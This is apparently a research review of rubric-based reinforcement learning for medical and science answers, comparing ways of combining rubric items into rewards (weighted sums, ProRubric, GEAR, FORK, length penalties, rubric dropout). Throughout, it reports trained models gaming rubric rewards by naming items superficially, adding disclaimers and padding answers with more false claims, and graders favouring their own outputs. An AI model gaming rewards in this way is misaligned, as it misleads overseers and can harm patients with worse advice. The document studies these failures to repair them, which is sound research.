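HealthBench's items have no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large models as the reference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it gave itself about 4.6 points more out of 100 than its general strictness would predict. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, gave itself almost 11 extra points. Five of the 12 models had ratios below 1, so the bias wasn't universal. It was stronger for penalties than for positive items, and stronger for emergency referrals and communication than for accuracy. This is worrying because penalties and emergency referrals include many of the items that protect patients.

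Self-preference has a less obvious effect on training than on rankings. An equal bonus for every answer in a group makes no difference to GRPO, so the harm comes from mistakes that the grader overlooks in only some of the answers. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they didn't train any models to test this.

A self-graded training run shows what such hacking could look like. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans and had an unchanged copy grade them. The scores it gave kept rising, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger grader. The later plans contained more superfluous detail. Self-preference may have contributed, but GPT-4o-mini produced a similar divergence when grading a model from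 another company, so a weak grader is enough to cause it.

### A warning sign that needs no second grader

Checking every saved version of a policy with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

The policy first writes ten answers to a prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap is

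average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, because answers written with the rubric in view are less likely without it. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write similar answers unaided. Its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four runs. With the weak grader, the gap stopped moving towards zero at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the training reward showed no sign of a problem.

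The panel gave the untrained model 75% of the available points in medicine when the model could see the rubric, but only 25% when it couldn't. Training with the weak grader never raised the score without the rubric above 38%. The model could evidently produce most of the required content once it knew what the items were, so most of the points it lost at first depended more on guessing what the rubric's writer had in mind than on medical knowledge it lacked.

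The gap can reveal only the grader's errors, because it measures how close the policy has come to writing what it would write with the rubric in view. If those answers are poor, the gap will still shrink. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept improving to the end of training, even though the policy's answers were getting worse in other respects.

### Covering the items and answering worse

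To look for that second problem, the researchers compared the final policy from the strong grader's medical run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of answers with the rubric and then without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

Ties and split votes complicate these totals, but the reversal also appears on individual prompts. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of them (70.4%), the trained model won with the rubric and the untrained model won without it.

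In the rubric-free comparison, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The last column shows the changes for the same policy on HealthBench's conversations.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | -0.85 | -0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | -2.91 | -1.38 |
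| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | -1.10 | -0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | -0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | -1.02 | -0.24 |

The answers became more complete but worse in almost every other way. A stronger grader reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. When GPT-5.4 alone judged all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

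The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench. Among 718 prompts where both methods had a majority winner, judges with the physicians' rubrics preferred the trained model on 68%, and judges without them preferred the untrained model on 57%. Both happened on 33% of prompts, compared with 70% in the main test. But the model was trained only on RubricHub's rubrics, so this doesn't show how a model trained on physicians' rubrics would do.

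The judges' instructions were also not really "rubric-free". They named the dimensions in the table, and two of these, conciseness and relevance, count against long answers almost by definition. Judges were also supposed to count false claims and to score an answer that listed many items with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That is a reasonable way to judge medical advice, but it describes the fault the researchers suspected. Judges with neutral instructions might have preferred the untrained model less often.

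*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine with other models, and its experiments point to adding up points as a cause. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of medical pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. Both judges usually preferred the trained model in dialogue and creative writing. The reversal in medicine therefore doesn't depend on one set of judges, but training with rubrics doesn't always cause a reversal.

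### What the items pay for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the answers got worse because rubrics mostly reward adding things. They had a language model classify 12,956 items from 500 medical rubrics. Items that check whether something is present in the answer carried 90.2% of the weight, items that check whether something is absent carried 8.6%, and the rest were unclassified. In HealthBench, which has explicit penalties, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

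| What the item checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain things, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Leaves out something undesirable | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
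| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The policy gained most on safety disclaimers, which a policy can attach to almost any medical answer. On factual items, it gained more from mentioning topics and making lists than from stating specific facts. Overall, it met 14.9 percentage points more of the presence-based criteria and 2.0 points fewer of the absence-based ones.

The weights also limit how much reward a careful answer could have gained. If the policy had also met every absence-based criterion, with nothing else changed, its reward would have risen by only about 4 points out of 100, while the presence-based criteria added more than 13.

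This division into presence and absence somewhat understates how well the rubrics detect errors, because half the weight was on specific facts, and an answer that gets one of those facts wrong fails the item. But a policy that writes more will also make more false statements that no item covers.

### Longer answers, more false claims

During the medical run with the strong grader, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On HealthBench's conversations, it grew from 2,067 to 3,444. The answers also contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

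The researchers compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training. Hard prompts have both lower rubric scores and more errors, so comparing different prompts would hide the link between higher scores and errors. When an answer met more presence-based criteria than usual for its prompt, it also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). Meeting more absence-based criteria was unrelated to length.

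The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to presence-based criteria either (-0.01). So the answers that covered more items contained more false statements mainly because they contained more statements. This can still be dangerous. If 5% of claims are false, independently of each other, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one false claim. An answer 2.8 times as long, with 56 claims, has a 94% chance.

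Answer length also affects how to read the fall in factual correctness. The judges rated correctness by the number of errors, giving a 7 for none, a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. A policy that wrote three times as much would therefore get a lower rating even if its individual claims were just as reliable. Whether a longer answer is worse depends on the reader. A physician can skip the padding and may notice a false claim, but a worried parent may do neither.

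Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. Testing their explanation would require changing the balance of presence and absence items in the rubrics and training again. Their results suggest that the balance can't be the only cause. The two medical runs used the same rubrics, but answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak grader and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. The weak grader's errors must have increased the reward for extra text, though each configuration had only one training run, so chance may account for part of the difference.

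### What human readers preferred

The most serious objection to these findings is that language models also judged the "true" quality. The panel models may all mark down long answers when physicians wouldn't, or they may miss errors that a physician would catch. The experts' verdicts on single items support using the panel as a grader, but they don't show whether its overall preferences match an expert's.

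No one seems to have published the blind comparison that would settle this, in which physicians, without a rubric, judge medical answers from before and after rubric training. The closest evidence comes from other fields and mostly favours the trained models.

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 experts in machine learning, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare research plans from their trained model and the original model. Three experts judged each of 100 pairs, with 45 minutes for each judgment. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. All three preferred the trained model's plan on 31 pairs and the original model's on 2.

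The experts' more detailed judgments resemble the ratings in the medical experiment. The trained model won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements and 72.5% on soundness, but only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary steps. Here too, training seems to have made answers more thorough and more complicated, but the experts thought the added thoroughness was worth the complication.

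Several differences could explain why. The researchers had seen answers get longer in early experiments, so they penalized any plan over 750 words, and they chose a version of the policy from before the graders' scores diverged. These steps addressed the most obvious forms of reward hacking. The experts checked the plans against the rubric items, which may have drawn their attention to coverage. Thoroughness is also more useful to a graduate student with months to carry out a plan than to a parent whose child has a fever.

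*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a smaller check in which a human reader compared answers to 100 science questions, shown in random order without the models' names. The reader preferred the trained policy 72 times and the untrained base model 6 times, with the rest tied or unclear. But the reader also saw a reference answer and the titles of the rubric items, so the judgment wasn't independent of the rubric. Another blinded study, in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), compared research reports by two trained systems, so it can't show whether training helped.

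The study of research plans also gives a reason to be cautious about models' overall preferences. Goel and colleagues had three frontier models compare the same plans as the experts, under the same guidelines. The kappa between the models' majority verdict and the experts' consensus was only 0.297. Those models were older than the ones on the medical panel, and research plans are harder to compare than answers about a fever. But if agreement is similarly low in medicine, physicians could prefer the untrained model much less often than the panel did, or not at all.

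## Is the cause missing items, or adding the items up?

Researchers have proposed two explanations for why rubric training might make medical answers worse. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the items, because most of them reward adding things. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets points for easy items make up for missing the most important one (*compensation* between criteria). If the first explanation is right, rubrics need more items about what to avoid, but if the second is right, a developer can keep every item and change only how the verdicts are combined into a score.

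Mahmoud and colleagues never varied the rubrics or how the items were added up, so their results could be explained by missing items or by the adding up. The other study kept the items fixed and trained models with several different rewards.

### Two scores that moved apart

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts from RubricHub with GRPO, using three random seeds. The reward was explicit aggregation, with Doubao-mini as the grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the trained models' answers to HealthBench's conversations on two sets of criteria, neither of which was used in training. The prompt-specific criteria measured coverage. The consensus criteria measured what the study calls *appropriateness*, which is roughly whether the reply makes the right decision for the user and states it clearly.

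Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tested them during training, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of the 300 steps.

One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model's reply was 10,890 characters long, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged that it failed both consensus criteria for the conversation, though a few sentences could meet both. The first requires a referral that is urgent without being alarmist, and that isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The second requires asking for the missing information or explaining which circumstances would call for emergency care.

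The measured fall in appropriateness depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.6-luna scored it at 33.7 before training and 14.4 after, while Doubao-lite, a relative of the training grader, scored it at 78.0 and 69.8. On 27.5% of all positive consensus items, Doubao-lite passed the untrained model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. For the trained models, the share was 44% to 46%. The policy had apparently also learned to write answers that this family of graders scores too high, which is a separate problem from missing items or how the items are added up.

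### Why a policy learns the easy items

Suppose a policy meets item i with probability pᵢ. Leaving penalties aside, its expected reward under a weighted sum is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Making an item 10 percentage points more likely to be met raises the expected reward by a tenth of that item's share of the total weight, whatever else the answer contains. If a reminder to drink fluids and a correct decision about whether a child needs emergency care have equal weight, they earn equal reward. The policy can already write the reminder, but the decision takes medical reasoning that a small model may not have, so training will tend to make the reminder common first.

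In a long rubric, an answer can also miss an important item and lose little of its score. One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 items worth 233 points in total, and the item "lists concrete urgent warning signs" is worth 10. An answer that misses only that item still scores 223 out of 233, or 96%. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes checking rubrics for this weakness with *failure score retention*, the highest score an answer can get while failing exactly one essential item.

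To measure these incentives directly, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a concrete rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by 1.1, so neither of the last two effects is larger than that of rewording. If the effects add up, deleting an answer's key advice and naming one more rubric item could raise the reward by about 6 points.

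These edits show what the reward encourages, but a weighted sum still gives points for the important item, so a policy gains nothing by dropping it. Compensation can explain why the policy learns easy items first, but not why it gets worse at something it used to do. For compensation to explain the decline, the added material has to do damage, for example by burying the referral, and the rubric has to lack an item that penalizes the damage. The explanation based on the sum therefore also depends on a missing item.

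### Groups of items that must all hold

The study's alternative, ProRubric, sorts the items into two to five groups that follow the steps of a consultation. For the car accident, the groups are recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every item in the group. Write qᵢ = 1 if the answer complies with item i and 0 if it doesn't, where complying with a penalty item means avoiding the error. Group k then gets the verdict

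sₖ = the product of qᵢ over all items in group k

and the reward is the weighted average of these verdicts, with each group weighted by the total Wₖ of its items' points. An answer that fails any one item in the emergency group loses all 59 points and keeps at most 75% of the score.

If the policy meets items independently of each other, raising pᵢ now increases the expected reward at the rate

(Wₖ / total weight) × the product of the other items' probabilities in the group

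An invented group of three items for the child with a fever shows the effect. The last two columns give the expected points gained by making an item 10 percentage points more likely to be met.

| Item | Points | How often the policy meets it | Gain under a sum | Gain in a group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks the child's age | 5 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Names the warning signs | 10 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.16 |
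| Recommends fluids | 5 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.12 |

For the first item in the group, the gain is 20 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.96. Asking the child's age becomes the most valuable thing to learn because the policy so rarely does it, and recommending fluids more often is worth little while the policy usually fails to ask about age. The calculation uses only the group's total of 20, so if a physician thought the warning signs deserved twice as many points as the child's age, the reward would no longer reflect that.

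Grouping can also leave a model with little to learn from. If no answer asks the child's age, they all get zero for the group. When the researchers merged each whole rubric into one group, every answer got the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets that GRPO compares.

After ProRubric groups the items, a language model rewrites each group as a short description ending in a *failure clause*, which names something that fails the group however good the rest is, such as presenting the car accident as non-urgent. Failure clauses can add requirements that the original items lacked, so ProRubric alone can't show whether adding up the items caused the problem. A variant called raw-AND is a fairer test because it uses the same groups but keeps the original items word for word, with an instruction that all of them must hold.

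### Same items, different rewards

The table gives the main results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three seeds for the trained models.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Separate items, weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
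| Same items in groups (raw-AND) | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same items, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the original items recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and asking the grader for one overall rating (implicit aggregation) recovered 10.7. Both also raised coverage. The larger model gave similar results, with 29.5 for the sum, 45.8 for ProRubric and 47.6 for the overall rating. This is good evidence that the way a reward combines items affects how a trained model answers, even when the items stay the same.

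The details of ProRubric seem to matter less. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered appropriateness only to 34.5, and giving partial credit for each group left it at 36.3. In medicine, a developer could apparently get most of the benefit by using the overall rating that Gunjal and colleagues already found to work best.

But the successful variants changed more than the arithmetic. Under raw-AND, the grader reads the group of items and returns a single verdict, so it may judge the text differently than it would when judging each item separately. Multiplying the verdicts on separate items would have isolated the effect of adding them up.

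The result of the reweighting is a problem for the compensation argument. The researchers tripled the weight of critical items, which made up 13.5% of the total, removed the weight of formatting items and duplicates, and turned items that asked for needless tests into penalties. If the trouble were mainly that easy items outweigh critical ones, these changes should have helped at least a little. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason they might not have. It shows that an item's real influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the grader's average score for answers that meet the item and for answers that don't. If a grader passes 95% of the answers that meet an item and 75% of those that don't, a 10-point item has only as much influence as a 2-point item would have with a perfect grader, and tripling its weight raises that to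 only 6 points. It is unknown whether this happened with the critical items.

The edits to untrained answers raise a similar doubt.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Raw-AND | One overall rating | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | -0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | -1.4 | -4.5 | -5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | -0.9 | -0.8 | -1.2 | -2.2 |

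Every alternative greatly reduced the reward for naming items, but none took away much reward when the key advice was deleted. The answers may therefore have improved more because superficial mentions earned less than because the key advice was protected. Under grouping, deleting the advice may have had little effect partly because the untrained model rarely completed a group, and an incomplete group had no points to lose. A trained model that completes more groups would lose more by leaving out the advice.

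The study also concludes that length isn't the cause, since halving the maximum length hardly changed appropriateness. This is only partly convincing, because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and a referral can be hard to find in 6,800 characters. A strong penalty for drifting away from the untrained model cut the answers to 4,100 characters and brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4, so the model had learned little. The best evidence that length isn't the whole explanation comes from a blind comparison that limited both models to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated ProRubric's medical answers above those of the model trained on the sum in 83% of the pairs with a clear winner.

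Adding up the items seems to do less harm when a policy isn't being trained to maximize the total. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the items and verdicts fixed, changed only how they were combined to grade answers, and found no consistent improvement. In the ProRubric study, the researchers also trained a model to imitate RubricHub answers, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. Its appropriateness was 66.3, higher than the untrained model's, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Those answers may just have been better than anything Qwen3-4B would write itself. Still, picking the best of six answers by rubric score evidently didn't do the damage that 300 steps of reinforcement learning did.

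### Making credit depend on other items

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, change the sum in a different way. Their method, GEAR, keeps a separate verdict for each item but reduces an item's credit if the answer fails another item that it depends on. A language model draws up these dependencies for each rubric before training. An item with one prerequisite gets the credit

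p × (a + (1 − a)λ)

where p is the grader's score for the item, a is the score for the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the answer fails the prerequisite completely. Lv and colleagues set λ at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 if the item only applies when the other one holds, as with a penalty for omitting a caveat about medical advice that the answer never gives.

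In the example of the confused father, calling an ambulance earned 10 points and recommending rest and fluids earned 8. Under GEAR, if calling an ambulance is a strong prerequisite, a reply that recommends only rest and fluids gets 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 points. That is much closer to the physician's judgment than 8, but the physician ranked this reply below a refusal, which gets 0. GEAR can't reproduce that ranking because a missing prerequisite can shrink an item's credit but can't make it negative. Putting all three items in one ProRubric group wouldn't work either, because a reply that only said to call an ambulance would get nothing.

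GEAR did better than a plain sum in training. On 500 HealthBench conversations, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.9 with GEAR and 56.7 with the sum, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.5 and 54.1. Qwen scored 55.8 when the dependencies were randomly rearranged, so the gain came from having the right ones. In a stricter version, failing a prerequisite removed all the credit for items that depended on it, and Qwen scored 54.6. Lv and colleagues think this version discards valid credit when the grader makes mistakes. The low score also suggests that strict conditions computed from separate verdicts may not help, so it matters more whether raw-AND worked because of its arithmetic or because the grader read each group afresh.

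These scores measure how well answers meet rubrics, much like coverage in the ProRubric study. People also compared 250 pairs of answers and preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether they were medically correct, so there is no evidence on whether GEAR prevents the fall in appropriateness.

Other researchers share the concern about compensation but provide less evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about images and set the whole reward to zero if an answer failed an essential item. It also changed the grading, so the overall gains don't show how much this rule contributed. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) used a similar rule for reasoning steps, ignoring a step's other qualities if it scored too low on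 logic or factual accuracy. The rule had no measurable effect, possibly because the researchers then added the step scores to other rewards, which could still compensate for a bad step.

### Outside medicine

The ProRubric study also trained models for science, dialogue and writing. It compared the four fields by having DeepSeek-V4-Pro score answers to 200 prompts in each on the same four general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and avoids unhelpful material. The table shows the change in score from the untrained model.

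| Field | Trained on a weighted sum | Trained on ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | -28.9 | -15.6 |
| Science | -11.2 | -3.7 |
| Dialogue | -7.1 | -0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, as in medicine, grouping the original items or asking for one overall rating worked about as well as ProRubric. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while grouping the items, asking for one overall rating, and rewriting the items one by one each recovered at most 3.2. Both the wording of the items and the way they are combined seem to matter in science.

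The incentives in science are also different. Science rubrics have only 7.5 items per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other fields, and the items often require actual derivations, so naming an item without discussing it earned nothing in science. But adding correct, unrequested material still raised the reward by 10.8 points in science, compared with 22.7 in medicine and 18.9 in writing. Answers in writing improved anyway, so rewarding extra material doesn't always make answers worse. The researchers don't know why writing was the exception.

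### How good is the measure of appropriateness?

None of the medical models trained by reinforcement learning matched the untrained model's appropriateness score of 54.1. However, that score partly reflects cautious answers that left out most of what the prompt-specific criteria required. Appropriateness is also a rubric score, based on about two items per conversation. On HealthBench's physician verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a macro-F1 of 0.62, close to the physicians' own 0.65. On criteria about how detailed a reply should be, it scored only 0.45, compared with the physicians' 0.57. These criteria are among the most relevant here because the answers have become four times as long.

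Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric had made the model worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's medical answers over the untrained model's in 67% of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%. So we can't tell from the lower appropriateness score whether a patient would be better off with the untrained model.

### Testing both explanations together

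An experiment in the appendix of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that the medical criteria are partly to blame, although the paper's abstract says they "are not to blame". The researchers added one item to every medical rubric. It required a response to answer what was asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. They then trained new models with three of the rewards.

| How the reward combines items | Original items | With the added item |
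| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |

The added item raised appropriateness by 6.3 to 8.2 points, not much less than the 8.9 to 10.8 gained by changing how the reward combined the original items. Coverage didn't fall. Making both changes recovered 17 to 18 of the 28.1 points lost, so each helped even when the other was already in place.

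The added item gave the missing-items explanation a better chance than an ordinary item would have. The researchers leave it out of ProRubric because it nearly duplicates the consensus criteria that measure appropriateness. It also made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight, far more than an ordinary item. The grader applied it badly, failing 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked a sample of those verdicts, it found about half of them unwarranted. Inserting extra rubric terms into the answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. The item therefore worked mostly as a penalty for added material, the kind of penalty Mahmoud and colleagues think rubrics lack.

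In medicine and dialogue, the case against the weighted sum is stronger, because changing how the reward combined the items helped even though their wording stayed the same. The study attributes the remaining loss to ProRubric's groups, whose points are still added together. But the sum can't be the whole cause, because the version with a single group has nothing to add up, and its appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. The rest of the loss probably comes from what the items leave out and from the grader's mistakes, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

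The two explanations also overlap. Lv and colleagues tried writing each dependency into the item itself and keeping an ordinary sum. An item about rest and fluids, for example, would count only if the reply also called an ambulance. Averaged over two models and three benchmarks, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Rewriting the items alone therefore gave more than half of GEAR's improvement, so a developer could describe the original fault as either badly specified items or a bad way of adding them up.

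The overlap ends when no item in the rubric covers an error. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that GEAR can't recover an item that nobody wrote, and neither can any other way of multiplying or linking the verdicts.

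## Which repairs work, and what judgment do they bring back?

When no rubric item covers an error, developers can change the items or check the answer without them, and researchers have tried both. Most of these repairs have a language model judge the answer as a whole, which the rubric was supposed to make unnecessary. For instance, the model decides which sentences an answer needs or which of two answers is better. Subtracting points for length, dropping items at random and giving each type of item equal influence don't require such judgment, and the last two still improved the trained models. Language models also judged the results, except on a few tests with answer keys.

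### Counting the sentences an answer needs

Coverage corresponds to what researchers on search systems call *recall*. They call the share of the content that belongs there *precision*. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add precision to the reward. In their method, FORK, a grader splits the answer into units of about one sentence each and decides whether each unit is necessary and whether it is factually correct. Precision P is the share of units that are both. With R for the usual weighted coverage, the reward is

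F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, this is the harmonic mean of P and R, which is low if either is low. A larger β gives coverage more influence.

Suppose a reply about a child's fever has ten sentences, eight of them necessary and correct, and earns 60% of the rubric's points. Then P is 0.8, R is 0.6 and the reward is 0.69. The policy then adds ten sentences of general advice, one of which meets a minor item and raises R to 0.65. Nine of the 20 sentences are now necessary and correct, so P falls to 0.45 and the reward to 0.53. A weighted sum would have risen from 0.60 to 0.65.

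To decide which sentences are necessary, the grader marks those that help to meet each item, and FORK divides one credit per item equally among them. If three sentences repeat the same warning, each gets a third of a credit for it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit across all items reaches a threshold that the grader sets.

FORK treats any sentence that helps with no item as unnecessary. If the physician forgot to write an item about ibuprofen, a correct and important warning about ibuprofen lowers the reward, whereas a weighted sum would ignore it. FORK also penalizes false statements that no item covers, but only slightly. In an answer with 20 necessary sentences and 80% coverage, one false sentence lowers the reward from 0.89 to 0.87, whether it gets a date wrong or recommends a hundred times the safe dose.

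Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts from RubricHub with several rewards. GPT-5.4 then compared the answers after training with the untrained model's, using the same "rubric-free" instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate against untrained model | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
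| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Weighted sum, absence-based items count for more | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Weighted sum, plus general items on necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Overall comparison with the untrained model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

On HealthBench's conversations, FORK raised the win rate from 7.1% with the original weighted-sum reward to 74.1%, while keeping almost the same coverage (25.2% against 25.9%). The improvement is larger than the paper's abstract suggests, because the abstract gives the original reward's win rate as 10.6%, which is the figure for another repair.

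Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that answers got worse because absence-based items carried too little weight. Giving those items more weight barely helped in this test, and the win rate on HealthBench fell slightly, to 6.3%. Adding more absence-based items might still help, since the test only changed the weights of existing ones.

Under the "overall comparison" reward, the grader judged whether the new answer was better than the untrained model's, considering coverage, necessity and correctness. This reward achieved nearly the same win rate as FORK, so a developer can get most of the improvement by asking for an overall judgment. However, the reward also closely resembles the test. FORK's clearest advantage is its higher coverage.

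Judging single sentences was also harder than judging whole answers. On 40 answers, the training grader's overall preferences correlated at 0.85 with the majority verdicts of three frontier models, but its direct judgments of which sentences were necessary correlated at 0.53. A version of FORK that relied on those direct judgments won 44.0% of comparisons instead of 68.0%.

The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. In another version of FORK, a model wrote the precision criteria for each prompt before training. That version won 20.7% of comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and 88.6% under instructions from a different study. FORK itself did well under both, winning 68.0% and 84.8%. A developer comparing repairs therefore has to decide what the judge should prioritize, and that choice can change which repair looks best.

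### Subtracting points for length

OpenAI now adjusts HealthBench scores for length in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Its system card for GPT-5.5 explains that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria and can be less useful to patients and clinicians. For the main benchmark, the adjustment is

adjusted score = score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) / 500

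where length is in characters and scores run from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 had the highest unadjusted score of the five models listed, 64.2, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters. The adjustment takes off 13.3 points, leaving it last with 50.9. GPT-5 moves into first place, going from 63.1 to 57.7.

This correction for length doesn't require anyone to judge the answer. OpenAI estimated the penalty rate by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. The baseline of 2,000 characters doesn't affect the ranking, because a different baseline would shift every model's score by the same amount. However, the correction penalizes 500 characters of warning signs as much as 500 characters of padding.

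Extra text raises scores at a rate of 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard but only 0.20 on the consensus criteria. This fits the finding in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that training can raise coverage without raising scores on the consensus criteria.

OpenAI describes the adjustment as a correction to an evaluation, not as a training reward. If a developer used it as a reward, adding a 100-character sentence would lower the reward by 0.6 points, so the policy would still gain by briefly mentioning any item that earned more than that. An empty reply would also get a 12-point bonus.

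### Dropping items at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the rubric as written but remove a random share of its items from the reward at every training step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining items, so GRPO can still compare them. The idea comes from neural networks, where randomly switching off units during training keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one.

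Let d₁ to dₖ be the points by which an answer is ahead of its group's average on each item. If each item has a probability f of being dropped, independently of the others, the answer's total lead has

mean = (1 − f)(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)

variance = f(1 − f)(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²)

Suppose two answers are each 10 points ahead, one from a single item and the other from one point on each of ten items. If half the items are dropped at random, both keep an average lead of 5 points, but the first answer's lead is either 0 or 10, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 1.6. The training signal is therefore noisier for an answer whose lead comes from one item. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation.

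The noise affects shortcuts and vital advice in the same way. An emergency referral may also be a single item worth many points. The penalty for recommending aspirin would be missing from about half the training steps.

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded answers during training, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the trained models on other benchmarks. The table shows Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B.

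| Training and test | Best score, full rubric | Late average, full rubric | Best score, half the items dropped | Late average, half the items dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

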